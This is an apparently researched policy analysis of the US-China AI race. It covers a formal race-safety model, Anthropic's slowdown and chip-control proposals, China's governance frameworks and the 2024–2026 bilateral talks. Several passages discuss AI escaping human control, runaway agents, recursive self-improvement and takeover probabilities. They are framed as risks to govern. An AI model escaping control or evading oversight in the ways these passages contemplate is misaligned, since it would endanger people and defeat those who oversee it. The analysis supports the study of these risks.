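*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of such a race. Each side has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. More safety means less speed, so the side with the higher c + (1 − s) wins. The winner then avoids disaster with probability s. For each side, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, and a disaster is worth 0. At e = 0 neither side minds who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

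Suppose there are two sides and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. It can also win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. The follower accepts defeat as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

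s = min(1, Δ/e)

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, so disaster follows four times out of five. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, and disaster follows once in five. This supports Anthropic's claim that a longer lead leaves more room for caution, until the lead, Δ, equals e. At that point the leader is fully safe, and a longer lead adds no more safety.

But lowering enmity can improve safety just as much. With the lead still at 0.1, cutting e from 0.5 to 0.125 also raises safety from 0.2 to 0.8. If a policy doubles the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also doubles e from 0.4 to 0.8, safety stays at 0.25. Chip controls therefore help only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. Under the logarithmic formula that links compute to the lag, doubling the compute gap would extend a seven-month lead to between nine and 16 months. If Δ is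 proportional to the lead in months, the controls would stop helping once they raised enmity by somewhere between 30 and 130 percent.

Amodei's limit is the case e = 1, where the leader's safety equals its lead. The follower is then willing to give up all its own safety to win. At e = 0.5 the follower also fears a disaster and holds back a little, so the leader can slow by twice its lead. How much the US can slow therefore depends on how Chinese developers would behave near the danger point. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Anthropic does have some evidence about practice, noting in its May paper that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. That record is poor, but it is weak evidence of what the same companies would do if they thought their next model might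 escape.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but an AI system several months behind can still be dangerous, especially if anyone can download it. The model also leaves out copying, which makes Amodei's limit too strict, because slower American progress would slow Chinese developers who learn from American AI systems.

Anthropic's nearest rivals are two American companies, OpenAI and Google, and chip controls on China do not lengthen its lead over either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no American laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Even a two-year national lead would not make companies slow down unless they agreed to or a law required it, so a slowdown would depend mostly on the second of Amodei's steps.

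Armstrong and his colleagues also found that information can raise the danger. A side that knows its rival's exact lead knows how much safety it has to give up to win. Inspections to enforce a slowdown would reveal some of this information, though the model doesn't include any agreements that those inspections would protect.

A very large lead in AI could be more dangerous than a moderate one if it provoked rivals to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme with strikes on data centres. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's plan, arguing that an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that its time to act was running out. It cites a warning by FP Analytics that China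 might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility counts against assuming that a larger lead is always safer.

Anthropic became more willing to slow down during 2026, while the best Chinese models seemed to be catching up, which does not fit the idea that a longer lead produces more caution. Amodei did not support the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and now says that pause made little sense because models then were too weak to learn much from. New evidence of danger seems to have changed his mind about slowing down, and the capability gap explains why he would limit the slowdown.

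His support for chip controls has been even steadier. Semafor reported that Anthropic, unlike Nvidia and Microsoft, backed stricter controls in March 2025. Anthropic still backs them.

### Who would gain from the plan

Anthropic has a large commercial interest in its own proposals. It filed confidentially to sell shares on June 1, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion, and published its report on self-improvement three days later. The November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He opposes letting the industry police itself.

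Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and a rich company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a new one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to suppress low-cost open models. A limit on the pace of progress, however, would hurt the leader most. Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason for someone else to set the limits. Amodei now largely agrees with Karpf on this, since he wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own models.

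Fudan University analysts also raised the commercial motive in June, but their stronger objection was about verification. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train a model in a private data centre and improve its algorithms without any outward sign. Several generations of models could also appear while diplomats negotiated. Anthropic itself had conceded that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons.

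The analysts add that thousands of start-ups and universities develop AI, so no agreement could cover them all. This argument is less convincing, because frontier training needs far more chips than most of them have, and an agreement could be limited to large clusters. Hidden progress in algorithms is the harder problem. Embedded evaluators could detect some of it in a company that let them in, but Beijing would need its own reasons to trust evaluators in American companies, and Washington would need access to Chinese companies.

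Anthropic's work for the US government makes that trust harder to win. Fudan University's analysts note that Claude was the first frontier model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, and they cite a report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the analysts say these restrictions mainly protect Americans. This refusal led the Defense Department to label the company a supply chain risk in February 2026, so Anthropic does not simply do what the government wants. A Chinese official could still reasonably doubt that it is a neutral judge of how far behind China should be.

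Jensen Huang disputes both premises. He sees recursive self-improvement as normal development and thinks tighter controls spur Chinese chipmaking. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argued in response to the June report that AI can improve itself only so far because of physical limits and the time that real-world work takes. Those limits may well apply to building data centres and running laboratory experiments, but they seem less likely to restrict writing code and testing new training methods, where Anthropic already relies heavily on Claude.

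### Would China join while the controls stay?

China's Commerce Ministry was attacking the chip controls before Amodei's essay appeared. In June it accused the US of having "repeatedly abused export controls" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). In September it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models while accepting that its cooperation is needed.

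China still wants talks on AI despite the chip controls. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in a July statement the ministry denounced "AI hegemony" and asked for more dialogue on AI. The two governments also agreed in September on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a slowdown, unlike a hotline, would require both sides to give up capability. If both halved their pace, the gap between their models would stay the same in points, but a six-month lag would become a 12-month one. China would accept second place for longer while the chip controls stayed in force.

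Noahpinion argues that China would be much more likely to cooperate on safety if the US were comfortably ahead. A follower with little hope of winning does have more reason to accept rules that restrain the leader, but a comfortable lead also gives the leader less reason to offer them.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) helps to show what the controls do to China's choice. They argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only for fear that the other will. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the outcomes are worth the following to China:

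| Chip controls | Both hold back | Only China races | Both race | Only the US races | Trust China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Kept whatever China does | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Lifted if China holds back | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The last column shows the threshold that p, the probability that the US will hold back, must exceed for China to do better by holding back too. Without controls, holding back is worth 4p to China on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so the threshold is two-thirds. Controls that reduce China's payoff by the same amount whatever it does leave the threshold unchanged, while controls that end when China holds back halve it.

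Amodei's plan matches the middle row, because he wants the US to keep its controls in place while it seeks an agreement. In this example, the controls give China no extra reason to join. They probably also reduce its trust, since Beijing already takes them as proof that the US wants to keep it behind. Anthropic's best answer is that the US cannot recall delivered chips if China breaks the agreement. This is a strong argument against exporting chips in exchange for promises, but a weaker one against renting them, because a data centre outside China can switch them off. Amodei wants to block rentals as well.

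Amodei's proposals for American companies would help talks with China more than the export controls he supports. In late August, a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, set out two principles for such talks. It said the governments should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the US should prove, including through outside audits, that any rules bind its own companies. The post attacked Anthropic by name, but mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposes, would largely meet the second principle. The export controls make the first harder to meet because he defends them on both safety and competitive grounds.

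### Talking before the lead grows

On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the administration to ask Beijing whether it would pause before assuming it wouldn't. It argued that talks need mutual self-interest more than mutual trust. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and it probably sees a rushed American model as the most likely source of an AI that nobody can control. If so, Beijing would value an American slowdown, and the US could offer one in negotiations whatever the size of its lead.

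The think tank proposed starting with an emergency channel, a narrow shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on keeping AI under control, and a joint presidential statement. None of these steps requires either country to give up chips or stop a training run. China's response would also show whether it is willing to discuss pacing at all, which Bessent and Amodei both have to guess.

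AI Futures Project would start with American rules but turn them into an international agreement as early as possible, because it thinks domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so, while an agreement could gain years or even decades. In an example with made-up numbers, it puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed and about 40 percent if the US slows as much as it can while staying ahead of China. On those numbers, such a slowdown is well worth having but leaves most of the risk.

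Anthropic also does not think the world has time to wait for a lead of 12 to 24 months. According to Fudan University's analysts, the company warned in June that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. New chip controls take months to affect the models that Chinese companies release, so the lead Anthropic wanted by 2028 might arrive only after the most dangerous period had begun.

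## China's proposals for international AI governance

China has published its own proposals for governing AI since October 2023. It wants equal access to AI technology and for AI to stay under human control. It has not asked for a limit on how fast anyone develops AI, which is surprising if lagging countries want to slow the leader.

### The international proposals

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's basic position in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published in the month that the US tightened its chip controls for the first time. China called for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". That last phrase closely fits American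 export controls, though the text does not name the United States. China also wanted developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and it supported talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

Freezing each country's chips at present levels would be hard to reconcile with equal rights to develop AI. A common ceiling would be more compatible with those rights, but China did not propose one.

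The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (July 2024) is a resolution China proposed to help poorer countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. It supports "equal opportunities" in designing and using AI and a "non-discriminatory business environment". But it favours technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so a seller can still refuse. It covers only civilian AI and does not mention human control of AI or the loss of it.

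The resolution had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. Washington's support suggests it saw no threat to its export controls in the wording. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the US for its help but also attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, is milder. It calls in one of its 13 points to "reduce and remove technology barriers", but drops the earlier complaints about monopolies and coercion. The plan favours the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves each government, including China's, to decide what is sensitive.

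On safety, the plan calls for timely risk assessments, emergency arrangements and shared information about threats. It also suggests platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety tests. Mutual recognition could be valuable between the US and China, since neither now has much reason to trust the other's results, but the plan lists it as help for developing countries.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. The proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Seven more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*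 (2026) put the number of founding members at 38 in November and reported that China was the first to ratify the agreement. WAICO is not yet fully operating.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as a goal. Neither account mentions inspections or limits on models.

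WAICO is outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), although the 2025 plan called the UN the "main channel". Beijing still says it wants a UN-led framework (Free Press Journal, *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, so the UN does not seem to regard it as a rival.

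### The safety framework at home

China's guidance for its own developers has changed much more than its international proposals. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the direction of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration.

Version 2.0, released in 2025, added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and called for circuit breakers that let people cut off a system that misbehaves. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the shift towards human control a "major leap". Wang wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

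The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models recursively improving themselves. It urges vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed people's ability to predict and control them. It also warns of a leap in automated cyberattacks. An appendix covers managing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The framework still makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

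The official framework treated the trend toward recursive self-improvement as already visible, going further than Fudan University's analysts had three months earlier, in June. The analysts cited critics who thought Anthropic had overstated how close recursive self-improvement was. They also noted that no published evidence supported the forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent.

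The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment considers it a useful guide to official thinking and a possible preview of technical standards and regulations.

### Does China want access, influence or safety?

The complaints about coercive measures are the best evidence that China's position comes from being behind. A government that only wanted to help poorer countries would not need to attack chip controls, and one that mainly feared AI might welcome them. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* similarly concluded that the 2023 initiative adopted the safety language of British and American proposals while prioritizing China's own access to AI and its sovereignty.

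This explanation could still hold despite Beijing's refusal of H20 and H200 chips. If Beijing wants a chip supply that Washington cannot cut off, a right to develop AI is more useful to it than a right to buy from Nvidia.

There is little evidence that China wants limits on the leader in AI. None of the 2023 initiative, the UN resolution and the 2025 plan proposes a cap on compute, training runs or capabilities. The closest China has come is the state broadcaster's demand in August 2026, as a condition for talks, that the US prove its rules bind American companies. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, the Commerce Ministry attacked it as a bid for hegemony. One possible reason for China's reluctance is that inspectors enforcing a cap would find out how many chips Chinese companies have, including smuggled ones.

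WAICO looks more like an attempt to win influence in poorer countries. Its founding members include Laos, Ethiopia and Cameroon, which can neither supply the advanced chips and lithography machines that China lacks nor slow American developers. Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

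Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. This is useful but small, since even if China kept all the places for WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a broader Chinese plan that includes measures on data, computing power and digital skills.

Influence abroad could also help China oppose American chip controls. The American chip rule of November 2026 singles out five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of WAICO. Nothing suggests that they were chosen because of their membership, but both governments now have their own reason to support China's complaints about the controls.

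Fear of AI best explains the domestic framework. Its guidance on circuit breakers and agents gives Chinese developers more to do and doesn't help them get chips. TC260 publishes an English translation with the Chinese text, so the framework is partly meant for foreign readers, but China would hardly need such detailed guidance to improve its image. In the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke cites the framework's warning and argues that both countries should slow the race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

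Not all Chinese officials and experts rank the dangers of advanced AI highly. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape human control, but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. The newsletter also found that China's official white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals, but not other ways AI could be misused for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

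Some of the fear is of American AI in particular. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities regard closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as national security risks. The two motives overlap here, because a country that is behind in hacking has good reason to fear the leader's models. Stricter rules for Chinese developers would not reduce the danger from American models.

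The Chinese government's concern about losing control of AI is probably sincere, but economic growth is still its main aim for the technology. That would explain why China issues increasingly serious warnings without proposing that anyone slow down.

### What binds Chinese developers

China's binding AI rules mostly concern content. Developers file their models with the authorities and undergo a security assessment, which covers what a model produces, not dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Compliance Week argues that regulators could extend the assessment to capabilities without a new legal theory. They would need standards that define which models to review and what evidence developers must submit. Inspectors already collect information about training data, algorithms and safety controls.

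China has no general AI law. Instead, it added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for particular uses. In 2026 these rules covered AI agents, companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. That year the authorities also shifted their attention from writing rules to supervising companies.

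Officials admit that testing is incomplete. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on China National Radio's website (央广网), quotes Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre as saying that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Another official described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

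### Safety in practice

According to a count cited by Anthropic, 10 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published no safety evaluations as of 2025. Those 10 may still have run tests, especially since regulators collect safety information privately. But outsiders cannot judge private tests, and a foreign government would have trouble relying on them in an agreement.

CAISI provides more direct evidence. It found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common attack, far more than American models did. The Chinese state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority also tested coding models, and similarly found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

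Some Western AI developers also have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral. Anthropic ranked first and Mistral last. xAI has far more compute than DeepSeek, and Mistral is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. A shortage of chips or a lack of regulation therefore cannot fully explain why some developers neglect safety.

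Moonshot did better with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because users can easily train a model to stop refusing requests, but teaching it what it never learned requires the missing material and the skill to train it. Because the framework is voluntary, Moonshot was probably acting on its own judgement or under informal pressure. One release does not establish a national practice, but it shows that at least one Chinese developer will give up some capability for safety.

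### Open weights as policy

China has promoted open release since the 2023 initiative, which called for AI technologies to be available "to the public under open-source terms". In July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). He also warned in the speech about how fast AI was advancing. A government plan published that day encouraged countries to build open-source communities together.

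Releasing model weights helps China gain influence and compete with American companies. Poorer countries can use a model without paying for its training, and American companies find it harder to charge high prices for their own. But the policy conflicts with the fear of losing control of AI, because nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model after release.

Chinese developers argue that openness also helps defenders, because cybersecurity teams can inspect a model, modify it and use it to protect their systems, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This is a real benefit, particularly for defenders who have no access to closed American models, but attackers get the same weights. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0 of the framework already reflected concern about the abuse of open-source models.

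*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that developers share no standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly, and proposed tiers of openness based on a model's assessed risk. China could adopt similar tiers without abandoning its stated policy, because its 2025 plan called for the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology. ByteDance already keeps most of its models closed, so official encouragement of open release is not an order. If regulators blocked a Chinese company's release of a strong model on safety grounds, that would be much better evidence that officials fear the risks than another warning in a framework.

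### Did Beijing's position move with the gap?

Four events since January 2025 changed the gap, or could change it, enough to test whether China's position depends on it.

| Event | Effect on the gap | What China did next |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Narrowed the capability gap | Published a milder action plan in July and added loss of control to its framework in September |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Widened the capability gap, especially in hacking | Warned of automated cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement in September |
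| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Narrowed the capability gap | Signed the WAICO agreement the same day and promoted open source the next |
| US rule on rented chips, November 2026 | Could widen the compute gap | Protested the next day, then called for coordination on AI risks |

China may have softened its language because it was more confident after DeepSeek's R1. But in the same month as the action plan, the US promised to license sales of Nvidia H20 chips, so better trade relations could also explain the change. China maintained its complaint and denounced "AI hegemony" a year later.

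Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a case in which the capability gap affected China's governance proposals. American models were well ahead of Chinese ones at hacking, and TC260's next framework featured cyberattacks prominently. But TC260 publishes a framework every September, and any government would worry about such models whether or not its own companies were behind. Beijing responded with more guidance for Chinese developers and did not propose a limit on American models.

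China proposed WAICO a year before Kimi K3, so the model cannot explain the proposal. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify the agreement on November 6, ten days before BIS filed the November rule, so the rule did not prompt ratification either. According to Tao, the Commerce Ministry protested that the rule interfered with normal trade and disrupted supply chains. This protest largely repeated the complaint of 2023.

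China has therefore kept demanding access both when the gap widened and when it narrowed. Its warnings have become more serious as AI everywhere has become more capable, which suggests that they depend more on the technology than on who leads. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen, three days after BIS filed the rule, that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, ed., *Xi meets Trump*, Guangming Online, 2026), a phrase also used in the 2023 initiative.

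## US-China talks on AI, 2024 to November 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. There is no public record of another round until 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in about six months. The two governments have agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not on limits to what either side builds.

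### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi arranged the Geneva talks at a summit in California in November 2023. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese side. Both governments said afterwards that they had exchanged views on AI's risks, but they issued no joint statement. Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

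The two presidents went further in Lima on November 16, 2024, by affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment in nearly the same words, so there is little doubt that they agreed to it. The US took on no new commitment, because it had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022.

The statement covers only the decision to launch, not the software used to warn leaders of an attack, and it includes no way to verify compliance. It also does not affect the AI race, since a country can keep AI out of launch decisions and still build the world's strongest models.

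### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, five weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) uses almost the same phrase and credits the meeting with bringing about a more pragmatic approach to AI.

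The summit's main result on AI was a plan to keep talking. The Center for American Progress describes the September talks as a follow-up to it. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and predicted that later meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels for dialogue "uncertain".

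### Washington, September 2026

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, according to Huxiu. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they discussed AI as part of a round of trade consultations. Finance and trade officials had therefore taken over work that security officials and diplomats did in 2024.

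Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, after which the two governments published separate lists of results. Beijing's list is in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and Washington's is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which match closely. Each government announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

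The two governments' accounts differ in two small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing's list still uses the term AI, so only the American side reports that agreement.

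Greer said the summit brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). This is consistent with the lists, because American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Two days after the lists came out, Beijing was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

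Before the talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes. The governments agreed to one, the emergency channel, and partly to a second: they set a month for the next meeting but no agenda on pacing. They announced no shared definition of a genuine security threat and no commitment to publish safety research, and the presidents issued no joint statement on losing control of AI.

### How the incident channel is supposed to work

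Neither government's list defines an AI incident. Bessent named runaway AI agents as one of the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). He later said each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17, more than seven weeks after the announcement, that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent leads the work for the US, but China had not clearly named anyone to lead its side when Huxiu described the channel in late September as still a concept. Neither side is known to have used it.

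The threshold for reporting matters because important warnings would be easy to miss if the two governments passed on every case of AI escaping control. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British institute, of 306 such cases in July 2026, or about ten a day. But a government that set its own threshold could withhold cases that embarrassed it. Huxiu reports that China wants equal terms and does not want Washington alone to decide what counts as a serious threat to national security.

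Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what Beijing wanted from the November talks in a post that Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The post says the two sides should first agree on which model behaviours count as a severe loss of control, then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one fails to report. It argues that without such reports nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop.

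A channel between rivals may not produce that record. Suppose a government believes there is a probability q that the other side will notice an incident and mistake it for an attack, and that this mistake would cost D. Reporting the incident costs C, because it reveals something about the model or the developer's security. The government gains by reporting only if

qD > C

In an illustration with invented numbers, D is 100 and C is 5. If an American agent got loose in a Chinese power company's network, q might be 20 percent. The expected loss from silence would then be 20, which is more than C, so Washington should call. If engineers stopped the agent inside the laboratory, q might be 1 percent and the expected loss only 1, so Washington would say nothing. The channel is therefore better suited to preventing misunderstandings than to collecting near misses, which a record of cases needs most.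 C is also probably higher for the US, because an alert about an unreleased American model could reveal abilities that no Chinese model has yet.

A duty to report incidents involving a country's own models is also harder to apply to open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country runs a modified Kimi model, its developer, Moonshot, may never learn about it, and Beijing would have nothing to report. The duty works best for closed models, most of which are American.

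Governments also have to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. That seems right, and is a reason to hold routine exchanges through the channel even with nothing urgent to report.

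### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before he left for Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on November 19.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report on the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, claims that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. It adds that Trump spoke of a strong shared interest in superintelligence but did not go into definitions. Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed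 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reproduces the Chinese readout, which contains neither claim.

| Point | American side | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Reported after Trump's remarks | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
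| AI always under human control | Not in Bessent's account | Xi urged it |
| Cooperation on "super intelligence" | Bessent expected the dialogue to advance | Trump called for it |

Chinese readouts are selective, so the omissions do not prove Bessent wrong. But both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, which makes it much firmer. Xi's call for human control is broader and vaguer than Bessent's claim, and it appears as Xi's own view, not something the two men agreed.

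Bessent's wording is also imprecise. He first referred to "any" military decision, then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would allow autonomous drones in a small engagement, and perhaps automated hacking.

An incident from the spring shows that having a human in the loop may guarantee little. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that American special operations analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. People made the decisions throughout, so the operation would have satisfied Bessent's rule even if the troops had boarded. A useful rule would also cover how officers check AI output.

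It is also unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's account of the trip mentions a separate meeting of experts. In the Chinese outlet Caixin on November 24, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. The caption to his article still described the session as due that month. The governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the session, held one privately, or failed to hold it on time.

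### Against global rules, for deals with Beijing

In 2023, under Biden, the US and China both signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. In March 2024 the US led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored. Biden was tightening the chip controls at the same time, so he evidently saw no conflict between signing shared declarations and widening the American lead.

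The Trump administration abandoned the declarations, refusing to sign the one from the Paris summit in February 2025. In July 2025 its AI Action Plan set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and recommended countering Chinese influence in international bodies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected global governance of AI.

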